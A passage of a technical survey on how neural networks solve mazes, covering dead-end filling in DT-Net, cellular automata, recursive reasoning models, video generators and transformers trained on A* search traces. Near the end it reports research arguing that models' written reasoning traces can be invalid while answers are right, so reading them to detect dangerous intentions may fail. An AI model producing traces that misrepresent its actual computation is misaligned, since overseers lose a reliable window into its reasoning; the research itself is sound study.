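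The wait at a junction always ends, because the maze is a tree. Garriga-Alonso later recognised the procedure as dead-end filling. Unlike the textbook version, it also builds the route from both ends while it removes the dead ends.

This difference could explain DT-Net's trouble with the start. If the start is a dead end, its only opening must be on the route, so positive paint can safely spread through it. In the ten-cell maze, positive paint from A would spread to both F and B, and B leads nowhere. Such errors would appear at the start or right next to it, which is where Knutson and colleagues often found them. The failure rate would also stay about the same as mazes grow, since every maze has only one start. This remains a conjecture. It does not easily explain why some of the failed drawings lacked large parts of the route, and Garriga-Alonso's reading is based on looking at one maze.

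In another respect, the learned rule is more capable than textbook dead-end filling, which removes cells but never restores them. Bansal and colleagues let their networks solve a maze for 50 iterations, then replaced the internal state with zeros, and the networks rebuilt the solution. When they inserted the state from a different maze instead, the networks returned to the solution of the maze in the picture. When they moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected the solution within very few iterations. Dead-end filling would handle the moved end easily, because the leftover piece of the route is now a short dead end, but it could not recover from the other two changes.

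Garriga-Alonso started this work to find examples of mesa-optimizers, the learned optimizers that Hubinger and colleagues describe. He concluded that the network is technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points marked in the picture. But that is all it can do, so he did not consider it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

It is debatable whether dead-end filling even technically counts as an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because an optimizer has to search for outputs or plans that score high on an internal objective. Dead-end filling does narrow down a set of candidate cells, and the marked start and exit determine which cells remain. But it never forms two routes and compares them, or predicts what would happen if a walker took a particular passage, so it isn't planning by Bush and colleagues' definition.

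### Training with loops

DT-Net and PI-Net were trained on mazes without loops, so training on mazes with loops might fix the problem. To test this, Knutson and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on 9 × 9 mazes with six levels of percolation between 0 and 0.99. They used three designs: DT-Net, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net, and FF-Net, an ordinary 30-layer network that cannot run for longer on harder mazes. They tested each network on 1,000 mazes for every combination of size and percolation.

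Raising the training percolation from 0 to 0.01 greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net, even though only about 15% of the 9 × 9 training mazes contain any loops at that setting. Knutson and colleagues suspect that the network switched to a type of algorithm that can handle loops.

However, training with loops also made the networks worse at larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger tree mazes perfectly after training on trees alone, but lost some of this ability when its training included loops. In general, accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes in size or percolation. The drawings were also less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any known algorithm.

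They do not establish why this happens, but the two tasks require different information. In a tree maze, the network only needs to know whether a cell has become a dead end, which depends on the cell's neighbours in the same way in a maze of any size. In a maze with loops, the network has to choose the shorter of two routes, which requires some measure of distance, like the tags in breadth-first search. Distances grow with the maze, and no cell in a 9 × 9 maze is more than 24 steps from the start, so a network could learn a representation of distance that works up to 24 and fails beyond it.

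The perfect scores at 99 × 99 came from the network with the simpler rule, which cannot choose between two routes, so success in much larger mazes is weak evidence that a network compares alternatives. In these experiments, the networks that had to choose between routes in training did worse in larger mazes.

The network's design seems to have mattered less than the training mazes. DT-Net and IT-Net differ in structure and training method, but they generalised about equally well overall. After training on trees alone, however, DT-Net was better at large mazes and IT-Net was better at mazes with loops.

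### Correct drawings from a state that never settles

Dead-end filling stops when nothing changes. Bansal and colleagues believed that their networks behaved similarly and owed their success to settling at a fixed point. To check this, Knutson and colleagues ran the networks on tree mazes for 3,400 iterations and examined the internal states from the last 400. They used topological data analysis, which can count the clusters and closed loops in a cloud of points. One cluster without a loop means the network has settled, while two clusters mean it keeps alternating between two groups of states.

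PI-Net settled at a fixed point in every maze, but DT-Net rarely did. At 59 × 59, DT-Net's state alternated between two points in 98 of 100 mazes and between two closed loops in the other two. Even at 9 × 9, it settled in only 15 of 100 mazes. DT-Net still solved all the mazes in the size test.

This is possible because the internal state contains much more information than the drawing. For example, if a state consists of two numbers and the drawing depends only on the first, the state can alternate between (1, 0) and (1, 5) without ever settling while the drawing stays the same. DT-Net has 128 numbers for each pixel, and its last layers reduce them to a decision on whether the pixel belongs to the route. Training scores only the drawing, so it doesn't reward the network for reaching a particular one of the many states that produce the right drawing, or for staying in it.

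A network can also settle without solving the maze. PI-Net settled in all the 69 × 69 mazes but did not solve all of them. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between the long-run behaviour of a network's state and whether its answer was correct. A common stopping rule, which ends the computation once the state has almost stopped changing, would never stop a network that alternates between two points.

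### Neural cellular automata

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state according to its neighbours' states. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life. In a *neural cellular automaton*, the update rule is a small trained network. For maze solving, each square of the picture, including the walls, is one cell.

Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a neural cellular automaton on the same collection of 9 × 9 mazes as DT-Net. The network has about 10,000 weights, and training took around three minutes. Each square has a state of 16 numbers and receives information only from the 3 × 3 area around it. At every step, about 80% of the squares, chosen at random, update. As Bansal and colleagues had done, they often continued training from states the network had already reached. They also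 added noise, erased parts of the state and sometimes swapped in a different maze halfway through.

The automaton solved every test maze at 59 × 59 in 2,000 steps, and all 1,000 test mazes at 201 × 201 in 13,000 steps. The 201 × 201 mazes have about 500 times the area of the training mazes. In plots of its activity, paths grow in parallel from the endpoints, then waves travel back from the dead ends and remove them until only the route remains. Etcheverry and colleagues describe this as a seemingly exact pathfinding algorithm and compare the exploration to breadth-first search. The second phase closely resembles the dead-end filling algorithm.

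The scores do not help decide between these descriptions, because each maze has only one solution and textbook dead-end filling would also solve them all.

In a separate test, Etcheverry and colleagues trained a larger automaton, with 41,000 weights, on mazes with several routes. These came from Maze-Hard, a collection of 30 × 30 mazes with solution paths at least 110 squares long. With routes from breadth-first search as the training answers, the automaton reached 94.7% accuracy. In one example, it first settled on a valid route that was too long, then changed to a shorter one and finally to the shortest. This shows that a strictly local rule can learn to replace one route with a better one, which dead-end filling cannot do. But the training and test mazes were the same size, so the result does not show whether this ability carries over to larger mazes. Recursive reasoning models, which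 can combine information from the whole maze at once, solve the same mazes in far fewer passes.

In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) used the same 30 × 30 mazes but let each square's current state determine which positions it reads from. These positions can lie outside the 3 × 3 area, so the rule is no longer strictly local. Their automaton drew a valid path in 98.56% of test mazes and a shortest path in 94.18%. A version with an ordinary 3 × 3 filter found a valid path in only 2.54%, so they conclude that purely local perception is insufficient.

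Etcheverry and colleagues' automaton succeeded on the same mazes, which contradicts this conclusion. Spitznagel and Keuper's short training runs are a more likely explanation. Their runs lasted 18 to 24 steps, with about half the squares updating at each step, while Etcheverry and colleagues used runs of 256 steps. In 24 steps, information that moves one square at a time cannot travel along a route of 110 squares. Spitznagel and Keuper reused earlier states, which effectively lengthened some runs, but apparently not by enough.

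They also tested their adaptive automaton, without further training, on 1,000 mazes from a different generator. This generator was based on Prim's algorithm, which grows a maze outwards by repeatedly attaching a new cell to the existing part. At 30 × 30, the automaton drew a valid path in 100% of these mazes and a shortest path in 99.4%. At 20 × 20, both figures were 100%.

This is good evidence that the automaton does not depend on the corridor patterns of its training mazes. But it did better on the new mazes than on mazes from its own training collection, which suggests that the new ones were easier. Prim's algorithm normally produces mazes with many short dead ends and only one route between any two points. If it did so here, the automaton moved from mazes that often had several routes to mazes with only one, while DT-Net failed when the change went the other way.

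### Changes that the automata have not faced

The two automata had few tests in common, and neither was tested on the changes that caused DT-Net to fail. The table compares DT-Net, the automaton that learned from 9 × 9 mazes, and the adaptive automaton.

| Change from the training mazes | DT-Net, tested by Knutson and colleagues | 9 × 9 automaton of Etcheverry and colleagues | Adaptive automaton of Spitznagel and Keuper |
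|---|---|---|---|
| Larger mazes | All solved up to 99 × 99 | All solved at 201 × 201 | No scores |
| Several openings at the start | 0.72 at 9 × 9 | Not tested | Not tested separately |
| Loops, after training on trees | Steep drop in accuracy | Not tested | Does not apply, because training included loops |
| A different generator | Not tested | Not tested | 100% valid, 99.4% shortest |

The most important gap is that the 9 × 9 automaton learned only from tree mazes whose start is a dead end, and its larger test mazes come from the same source. Its rule could therefore have the same weaknesses as DT-Net's and still score perfectly at 201 × 201. The tests also don't combine changes, so the automata that learned to handle several routes have no scores on larger mazes with several routes. Knutson and colleagues' networks lost accuracy on such mazes after training with loops. The maze library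 they used has settings for size, loops and start position, so the same tests would be easy to run on the automata.

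## Refining a complete route over several passes

In the networks of the previous section, information about distant parts of the maze reaches a square only through its neighbours. Recursive reasoning models and video generators can instead draft the whole route early and then revise it over several passes. Revision is a form of search if the system checks its drafts against the goal and keeps the better ones. But the later passes might only make small corrections to a route chosen at the start. Reading out the draft after each pass gives researchers some evidence about which is happening, although a draft does not show how the network produced it.

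### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025, together with Maze-Hard, the collection of 30 × 30 mazes with shortest routes of at least 110 steps. HRM keeps an internal state z, with a set of numbers for every square of the maze x, and applies the same block F up to 16 times:

```
z₀ = a fixed starting state
zᵢ₊₁ = F(zᵢ, x)        for i = 0, 1, ..., 15
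route = h(z₁₆)         read the route from the last state
```

One application of F is called a *segment*. In each segment, a fast module updates four times and a slow module updates twice. Each update runs through four transformer layers, so a segment has 24 layers in total. A single layer can pass information between any two squares, so information about a distant dead end does not have to travel along the corridors. After each segment, a small extra output determines whether the model stops.

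During training, the procedure compares the route with the correct one after every segment and adjusts the weights as if that segment were the only one. Training then needs far fewer computing resources, but the justification for this method depends on correct answers being fixed points, which further segments leave unchanged.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested this assumption mainly on Sudoku and found that it often fails. HRM solves 55% of a collection of extremely hard puzzles, yet it sometimes fails on a puzzle with one blank cell. It kept a stable answer on such nearly complete puzzles only about 75% of the time. All its training puzzles were hard, so easy puzzles are out of distribution. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared when they added partly solved puzzles to the training set.

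They also tracked the error from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, it usually stays level for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero. The drop comes at a different point for each puzzle, so the average over all test puzzles falls smoothly, which looks like gradual refinement.

HRM behaves more simply on Maze-Hard. When it finds the right route, it nearly always does so within the first few segments, and it hardly ever plateaus for long. In most failures, its state keeps changing when it should have settled, and these later changes can spoil a correct route. DT-Net's state rarely settled either, but its drawing stayed correct. Less often, HRM settles on a wrong route.

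### Search or guessing

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM seems to guess rather than reason. In Sudoku, its state moves to the closest fixed point, whether or not that point encodes a correct answer, and may stay there permanently. If HRM is guessing, more guesses should improve its accuracy. On Maze-Hard, a majority vote among ten versions of the network, saved at different times in training, raised accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%. Voting over the original maze and a copy with start and exit swapped gave 76.7%, and combining the two methods gave 93.3%.

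The gain from voting shows that the saved versions fail on different mazes. It is weaker evidence about what happens within one run, since a randomised search would also benefit from several attempts. The evidence that the model guesses is stronger in Sudoku, where the state can stay near a wrong answer for many segments and then jump to the right one. In mazes, the model makes most of its progress in the first few segments, and Ren and Liu treat each segment as a single step.

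HRM could use its segments to search for a route in several ways. Breadth-first search that advances one square per layer would need 110 layers, or nearly five segments, for a 110-step route. The network could also join short pieces of corridor into longer ones. If each round doubled their length, seven rounds would cover 128 steps and fit easily into one segment. Nobody has shown that HRM uses either method. To find out, researchers would have to examine the layers inside a segment, for example with the probes and interventions that a later section describes for a Sokoban-playing network.

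The maze results also depend on how routes are scored. A maze in this collection can have millions of shortest routes, but the usual scoring rule for HRM counts only the one stored in the dataset as correct. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, retrained HRM and accepted any shortest route. Their best version scored 84.6% this way and 16.7% under the usual rule. Ren and Liu report "exact accuracy", which suggests that they used the usual rule. If so, some of the failures they count may be correct routes, and voting may have helped partly by favouring the stored route.

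All of Ren and Liu's maze tests used Maze-Hard, so the results do not show how well HRM performs on mazes of other sizes or from other generators. Given HRM's failures on easy Sudoku puzzles, small mazes with short routes would be an obvious test.

### Reaching the exit and finding the shortest route

Davis and colleagues' own system, the Lattice Deduction Transformer, works with a draft that can leave squares undecided. It solves a maze as follows:

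1. At the start, every open square may be on or off the route.
2. A transformer rates both options for each square, and the program removes any option with a rating below about 10%.
3. If some squares are still undecided, the program picks one at random and gives it the option that the network prefers. Then step 2 begins again.
4. If the network signals a contradiction, the attempt starts again from the original maze.
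5. The program runs 64 attempts in parallel and returns the first complete draft that the network accepts.

This is search, but the designers built in much of it. The network learned to rate options and detect contradictions, while the program makes the random choices and restarts failed attempts.

Training on only one correct route per maze penalises the network for drawing another that is just as short. Davis and colleagues therefore also trained with 512 randomly chosen shortest routes per maze. An option then counts as possible if at least one of these routes uses it and agrees with the draft so far. This raised accuracy on Maze-Hard from 99.0% to 99.8%. The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor to HRM, reached 91.9% under the same scoring. For every system, Davis and colleagues chose the version that scored best on the test mazes, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

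They then examined every failure from six training runs, each tested on 1,000 mazes:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Route two steps too long | 22 |
| Route 4 to 10 steps too long | 8 |
| Route 16 steps too long | 1 |
| Shortest route plus stray squares | 1 |
| Route that does not reach the exit | 1 |
| No answer in time | 3 |

Of the 33 wrong answers, only one failed to connect start and exit. A route longer than the shortest one must be at least two steps longer. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every step changes the colour, so the lengths of any two routes between the same squares differ by an even number. In the ten-cell maze with a loop, for example, the two routes from A to J take five and seven steps.

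The system therefore almost always connects start and exit, and most of its few mistakes come from choosing the longer of two connections. Connection is easier to check than length, because a gap in the route can be detected from the squares next to it, while whether a route is the shortest depends on the whole maze. The network's contradiction signal does not detect routes that are slightly too long, and neither does the program, which accepts the first complete draft. Collecting a few complete drafts and keeping the shortest might remove some of these errors.

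Language models make the same kind of mistake, though much more often. In October 2026, Davis and colleagues gave three models 50 mazes from Maze-Hard as text and asked for the completed grid. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra found a shortest route in 26% of the mazes, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 12%. The most common failure, in 14 to 21 mazes per model, was a route that reached the exit but was too long. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed grids, usually with a row of 29 characters instead of 30, so the low scores partly reflect trouble writing out the grid.

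Davis and colleagues tested their maze solver only at its training size, but they tested a Sudoku variant made of joined hexagons at larger sizes. After training on puzzles with four to six hexagons, the system solved 77% of those with seven to ten and gave wrong answers to 16%. With ten hexagons, it solved 50% of the puzzles, gave wrong answers to 31% and ran out of time on the rest. The search still found complete solutions that the network classified as correct, but its classifications had become unreliable. Built-in search therefore works beyond the training sizes only as long as the learned check remains accurate.

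The drafts are easy to read because each one shows which squares the network has settled and which are still open. They do not show why the network ruled out an option or whether it represents route length.

### How a video generator forms a route

A video generator can solve a maze by producing a clip in which a figure moves from the start to the exit. Many such generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, which is called *denoising*. In training, a real clip x₀ is mixed with noise ε, and the network learns to predict the difference v between the two:

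```
x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε       mixture, from t = 0 (clip) to t = 1 (noise)
v = ε − x₀                   what the network learns to predict
x̂₀ = x_t − t·v               estimate of the finished clip
```

If the prediction is exact, the last line gives x₀. When generating a new clip, the network starts at t = 1 and works towards t = 0. Its early estimates are blurry, but they include every frame and therefore a draft of the entire route.

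Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, used these estimates to find out when a model settles on a route. They studied Wan2.2-14B, which takes 40 denoising steps, and a version of HunyuanVideo-1.5 that takes eight. Neither model received extra training on mazes. In the main task, Frozen Lake, an elf must cross a grid to a gift without stepping on frozen lakes. The grids have obstacles rather than corridors, so they are less maze-like than the grids in Maze-Hard.

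Newman and colleagues measured how much the picture changed in each grid cell during the unfinished clip, then compared this map of movement with the one from the finished clip. On 4 × 4 grids, the similarity averaged 93% after five of Wan2.2's 40 steps, and by step 10 the maps were almost identical. Although the measure ignores the order in which the elf visits the cells, it shows that later steps mostly sharpen the picture and rarely change the route. On larger grids, the route seems to settle somewhat later.

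The route depends heavily on the initial noise. When Newman and colleagues added fresh noise to a partly finished clip and let the model continue, the new route differed from the old one by at most 25%. Clips that started from different noise differed by 68%.

The model usually keeps a route even after it turns out to cross a lake. This is evidence against a gradual search over the denoising steps, which would drop such a route. On 10 × 10 grids, only 1.8% of randomly chosen clips showed a valid route. The model could still compare routes during the first few steps, since each step is a full pass through a very large network. The early drafts don't reveal whether it does, because they show only the route it chose.

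Because the model commits to a route early, Newman and colleagues could add a search of their own. Their program starts many clips, stops each after a few steps, and scores the draft by how close the elf gets to the gift and how much time it spends on lakes. It then finishes only the best two. This took as much computation as ten complete clips and raised success from 86.8% to 98.7% on 4 × 4 grids and from 9.9% to 19.7% on 10 × 10 grids. The model generates the candidate routes, but the program compares them, which requires the positions of the lakes and the gift.

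### Route length, clip length and obstacles

Even with this screening, Wan2.2 rarely succeeded when the route was long. On 8 × 8 grids, success correlated strongly with route length (−0.81) and had almost no correlation with the share of lake cells. Wan2.2 succeeded reliably on routes of up to nine steps, but less than 10% of the time on routes of 13 or more. HunyuanVideo-1.5 almost never succeeded on routes longer than nine steps.

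However, a Wan2.2 clip lasts only about five seconds, so the elf may run out of time. To test this, Newman and colleagues chained up to three clips, starting each new one from the previous clip's last valid position. Success rose from 16.4% to 67.3% on routes of 10 to 13 steps, but only from 2.4% to 14.6% on longer routes, because errors add up from clip to clip. Chaining also uses up to three times as much computing, and the program chooses where each new clip begins. Even so, the large gain on medium-length routes suggests that the limit near 12 steps is due in good part to clip length rather than difficulty finding the way.

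The number of lakes hardly matters, but their position can matter a great deal. Newman and colleagues built a few grids to show this. In grids with more than 75% lake and a single narrow corridor, 69% of Wan2.2's clips succeeded. In others, the gift was right next to the elf's starting point but behind a lake cell, and the route around it took four or five steps. Only 6% of these clips succeeded, although the route was well within the model's usual range. In most failures, the elf walked straight across the lake.

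A heuristic such as "head for the gift" would explain this result, whereas a planner that predicted the consequences of each route would reject the one across the lake. With detours of eight steps, the most common failure was instead that the gift slid towards the elf. The clip then ends as the prompt specified, but the maze no longer matches the first frame. Only four grids were of the decoy type, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 69% and 6% is unlikely to be due to chance.

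### Training on easy mazes and testing on harder ones

Video models solve mazes much better after training on them. In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced VR-Bench, a collection of 7,920 clips. It covers regular mazes, mazes with curved corridors, 3D mazes, fields of traps and Sokoban puzzles, each in three levels of difficulty and several visual styles. They trained a smaller Wan2.2 model to reproduce clips of correct solutions.

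Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, took the model trained on examples and continued with reinforcement learning. For each maze, the model generates eight clips, and a program tracks the moving figure. The largest part of the reward depends on how much of the shortest route the figure completes before its first mistake. (Wan and colleagues had also called their model Wan-R1, so the name can refer to either.)

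The table gives the percentage of clips that follow the shortest route exactly, after training on easy mazes only.

| Type | Examples only: easy / medium / hard | With reinforcement learning: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.0 / 4.2 / 0.0 | 87.5 / 66.7 / 29.2 |
| Curved corridors | 83.3 / 66.7 / 54.2 | 79.2 / 45.8 / 20.8 |
| Field of traps | 62.5 / 0.0 / 12.5 | 79.2 / 100.0 / 75.9 |
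| 3D | 41.7 / 0.0 / 4.2 | 87.5 / 95.8 / 91.7 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 75.0 / 12.5 / 4.2 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved results on four of the five maze types but worsened them on curved corridors. Liu and colleagues miss this in their discussion because they credit their model with a score on hard curved mazes that, in their results table, belongs to the model trained on examples. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests about 24 mazes per table entry, so small differences mean little.

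The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The second model had the same training as the first plus more, and its reward included the measure reported in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that it generalises better because it tries several routes per maze instead of imitating one. That is plausible, but rewarding it for following the shortest route would also help it on this test.

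VR-Bench also reports how often the figure ends at the goal. On hard regular mazes, this happened in 58.3% of clips after training on examples, but none followed the shortest route. With reinforcement learning, the figure ended at the goal in only 41.7% of clips, but 29.2% followed the shortest route. Only the end point is measured, so a figure that passes through a wall can still count as successful. Ending at the goal is therefore weaker evidence of maze solving than reaching the exit in a simulator that enforces the walls.

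New visual styles caused a different kind of failure. The model trained with reinforcement learning found exact routes on 90.3% of the fields of traps, but on none of them when the textures changed. On 3D mazes, its rate fell only from 94.4% to 79.2%. The model probably failed to recognise the traps in their new textures.

More recent video models can also learn from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5 on 9 × 9 mazes drawn as realistic hedge mazes. Omni 1.1 made smaller errors when the prompt included solved mazes, and it improved clearly with five examples. Seedance 2.5 did worse overall, and additional examples could increase its error. The score measures how much the drawn path overlaps with the correct one, so partly correct routes receive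 credit and the scores cannot be compared with the percentages from VR-Bench. All the mazes were the same size, so the results also do not show whether the newer models can handle longer routes than Wan2.2 can.

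## Search steps written out as text

A network can write out a search step by step instead of revising a hidden draft. A language model produces text one *token* (a word, number or symbol) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the model writes down which cells it has examined and which remain, the text serves as the memory of the search. Researchers have trained transformers to do this using logs from ordinary search programs. A program can then check the model's log line by line, which is not possible with the hidden states of HRM or a video generator. It is less clear whether the log shows how the model found its route.

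### A* as a sequence of tokens

Most of these logs come from A* (pronounced "A star"), a search algorithm from 1968. Breadth-first search ignores where the exit lies, but A* uses the exit's position to decide which cell to examine next. For each cell n, it computes

```
f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n)    steps from the start to n
h(n)    estimated steps from n to the exit
```

In grid mazes, the usual estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the exit, ignoring walls. A* keeps an *open list* of cells it has found but not yet examined. At each step, it moves the cell with the smallest f from the open list to a *closed list* and adds that cell's new neighbours to the open list. Because the estimate never exceeds the true distance, A* has found a shortest route when it moves the exit to the closed list.

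In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) wrote these steps as text using two commands. "Create" adds a cell to the open list, and "close" moves it to the closed list. The log below is for the ten-cell tree maze, with the start at A and the exit at J. The two numbers are g and h, and letters replace the original coordinates.

```
A---B---C   D---E
|           |
F---G---H---I---J

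create A 0 5
close  A 0 5
create B 1 4
create F 1 4
close  B 1 4
create C 2 3
close  C 2 3      (dead end)
close  F 1 4
create G 2 3
close  G 2 3
create H 3 2
close  H 3 2
create I 4 1
close  I 4 1
create D 5 2
create J 5 0
close  J 5 0      (exit)
plan   A F G H I J
```

B and F both have f = 5, so these values don't identify the right one. Ties are broken alphabetically, so A* examines B and C first and reaches a dead end. The estimate becomes useful at I, where D has f = 7 and J has f = 5, so A* closes J and never examines D.

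This kind of log is called a *trace*, and it also determines the route. A* created J right after closing I, so I comes just before J on the route, and the same rule leads back through H, G and F to A. A model that writes a trace can try both B and F and choose between them once it has reached J, while a model that writes only the route has to choose with its first move.

### Training on traces or on routes alone

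Lehnert and colleagues trained some transformers on A* search traces followed by routes, and others on routes alone. On more than 90% of unseen mazes, the trace-trained models reproduced the A* trace, thousands of tokens long, without error. The route-only models did much worse when they had 100,000 training mazes or fewer, while the trace-trained models stayed accurate. Even the smallest trace-trained model beat a much larger route-only model.

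The advantage grew with maze size. However, Lehnert and colleagues tested each model on mazes made with the same generator settings as its training mazes, so they did not test transfer to larger mazes. The scoring in the comparison across sizes was also lenient, since a model had 64 attempts at each maze and only one had to give a shortest route.

The gap was smaller in Sokoban, where models with 45 million weights found optimal solutions to 86.8% of unseen puzzles after training on solutions alone and 90.8% after training on traces. Lehnert and colleagues then had the trace-trained model write 32 traces for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, and trained the model further on these. After three rounds, the model, which they named Searchformer, solved 93.7% of the unseen puzzles optimally, with traces 26.8% shorter than those of A*. But the selection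 considered only a trace's length and final solution, so nothing in this training required the steps leading to the solution to form a valid search.

### Depth-first traces and larger mazes

A *depth-first trace* follows one corridor to its end, backs up to the last fork and tries the next corridor. In the ten-cell maze, one such trace is A B C B A F G H I D E D I J, the same route the left-hand wall follower takes. This trace is easier to write than the shortest path because it needs no lookahead at forks.

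Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, used both tasks to study transfer to larger mazes. They kept the grid at 8 × 8, so that training covered the token for every cell, and varied how many cells the maze occupied. A transformer trained on depth-first traces in mazes of up to 32 cells did poorly on larger ones. When its training also included shortest paths in mazes of up to 64 cells, it could write depth-first traces for larger mazes too. Transfer also worked in the other direction, from long depth-first traces to shortest paths. Results varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their initial weights.

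The jointly trained model had already seen mazes of up to 64 cells in a different task. The result therefore shows that it transferred a skill from one task to another, but not that it could handle mazes larger than any in its training. For arithmetic and text tasks, Cai and colleagues also tried pairing the main task with an unrelated longer one, which did not help. They did not run this control for mazes, so longer inputs alone might explain some of the improvement there.

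Long traces have another drawback, which is that the model has to find the relevant lines in an ever longer text. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, avoid this by giving the network only one step of the search at a time:

1. A program keeps a stack of maze states, each written as a grid of characters that marks the current position and the path so far. It takes the top state from the stack.
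2. For each open neighbour of the current position, the network writes a new copy of the whole grid with the position moved there.
3. The program puts these copies on the stack. If there are none, the position is a dead end, and the next state on the stack lies on another branch.

A small transformer was trained on searches in 120 tree mazes and tested on 45 unseen ones, with ten start-goal pairs in each. The mazes measured 11 × 11, 21 × 21 or 31 × 31 squares, including walls. The system failed in one of 450 searches, in a 31 × 31 maze. Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model about 778 times as large, completed none of the searches in the same role.

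The network generalises well to new mazes because its task is almost the same in every maze. It checks the four squares around the current position, which the designers marked in its input, and copies everything else. The program supplies the memory and the backtracking, so the search is built in and the network learns one step of it. The training and test mazes also had the same three sizes.

### Correct and swapped traces

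If a model learns to search by imitating traces, training it on the wrong traces should make it perform much worse. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with transformers of about 380 million weights, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes of size 30 × 30. One group of models learned from correct A* traces, another from *swapped* traces, and a third from routes alone. In the swapped data, each maze was paired with its own correct route but the trace of a different maze.

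They also wrote a program to check the traces. It keeps its own open and closed lists and rejects any trace that, for example, enters a wall, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or leads to a different route from the one the model gives. A route counts as correct if it reaches the goal legally, even if it isn't the shortest.

The table shows the percentage of correct routes on 1,000 test mazes of each type. "Trees" and "random walls" are the two kinds of training maze. Wilson's algorithm produced the training trees, and the random-wall mazes can contain loops.

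| Test mazes | Trees, routes only | Trees, correct traces | Trees, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (trees) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal (trees) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (trees) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
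| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

The models with swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they found about as many routes as the models with correct traces, and sometimes many more. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that swapped traces can improve generalisation to new kinds of maze. That holds for the models trained on random walls, and a second training run confirmed it with a somewhat smaller gap. The evidence from the models trained on trees is weaker, because swapped traces made little difference on other tree mazes and neither model could handle random walls. The last row shows a large advantage on random walls, but the models trained on these mazes, so the result is not evidence of generalisation.

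Part of the difference may come from how hard it is to finish a correct trace. Across all test mazes, 31% of the traces from the random-wall model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. Many attempts ran to the 32,000-token limit without producing a valid route. A model that only has to write something that looks like a trace may reach the route more often.

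Swapped traces still show which coordinates lie next to each other and how a route advances through a grid, which could help a model that starts with random weights. Writing thousands of tokens also gives the network more computing steps, whatever the tokens are. These explanations would fit the results of an experiment in which Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy fell as the swapped share rose, then recovered as it approached 100%. The researchers suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

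Qwen3-8B, a language model that had already trained on a large amount of text, gave different results. It did worse with swapped traces than with correct ones on every type of maze, and usually worse than with routes alone. After further training on 50,000 Wilson mazes, it solved 78.2% of depth-first mazes with routes alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. On the caves, the figures were 61.5%, 53.4% and 38.1%, in the same order. Valmeekam and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as largely consistent with their others.

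### Reading a trace as evidence of search

Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes reached the right route after an invalid trace, though rarely on familiar mazes. For the model trained on trees, 97.7% of the correct routes on Wilson mazes followed a valid trace. A separate experiment used training traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On mazes that needed traces within that range, 88% of correct routes followed a valid trace, and accuracy was 68%. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 52% did, and accuracy was 16%. Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct routes after invalid traces in Lehnert and colleagues' original models.

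Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved accuracy but made valid traces less common among correct routes. In the random-wall model with correct traces, accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

The length of a trace is also a poor guide to how much searching a maze requires. The rank correlation between the length of the tree-trained model's traces and the number of steps A* needed was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but only 0.02 on random-wall mazes. The model solved only five of 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal, and often wrote until it ran out of space. These grids are trivial for A* but were unlike anything in the model's training.

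The same group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), uses these experiments to argue against treating such text as a record of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues extend the argument to AI safety, where researchers hope to detect dangerous intentions by reading what models write before they answer. They think relying on this is unwise and recommend checking the answers instead. They claim only that a model can benefit from traces that aren't meaningful, not that traces can never be meaningful.

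*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, limits how far the maze result extends. It repeated the swap with artificial school maths problems, where a program can check every step. On problems of up to 15 operations, the range covered in training, a model with swapped traces answered 82% correctly, compared with 88% for a model that wrote no trace. On problems of 20 to 23 operations, the model with swapped traces scored 16 to 17%, close to the score from always answering zero. The model with correct traces scored 83% at 20 operations and 58% at 23, so the content of the traces clearly mattered for harder problems.

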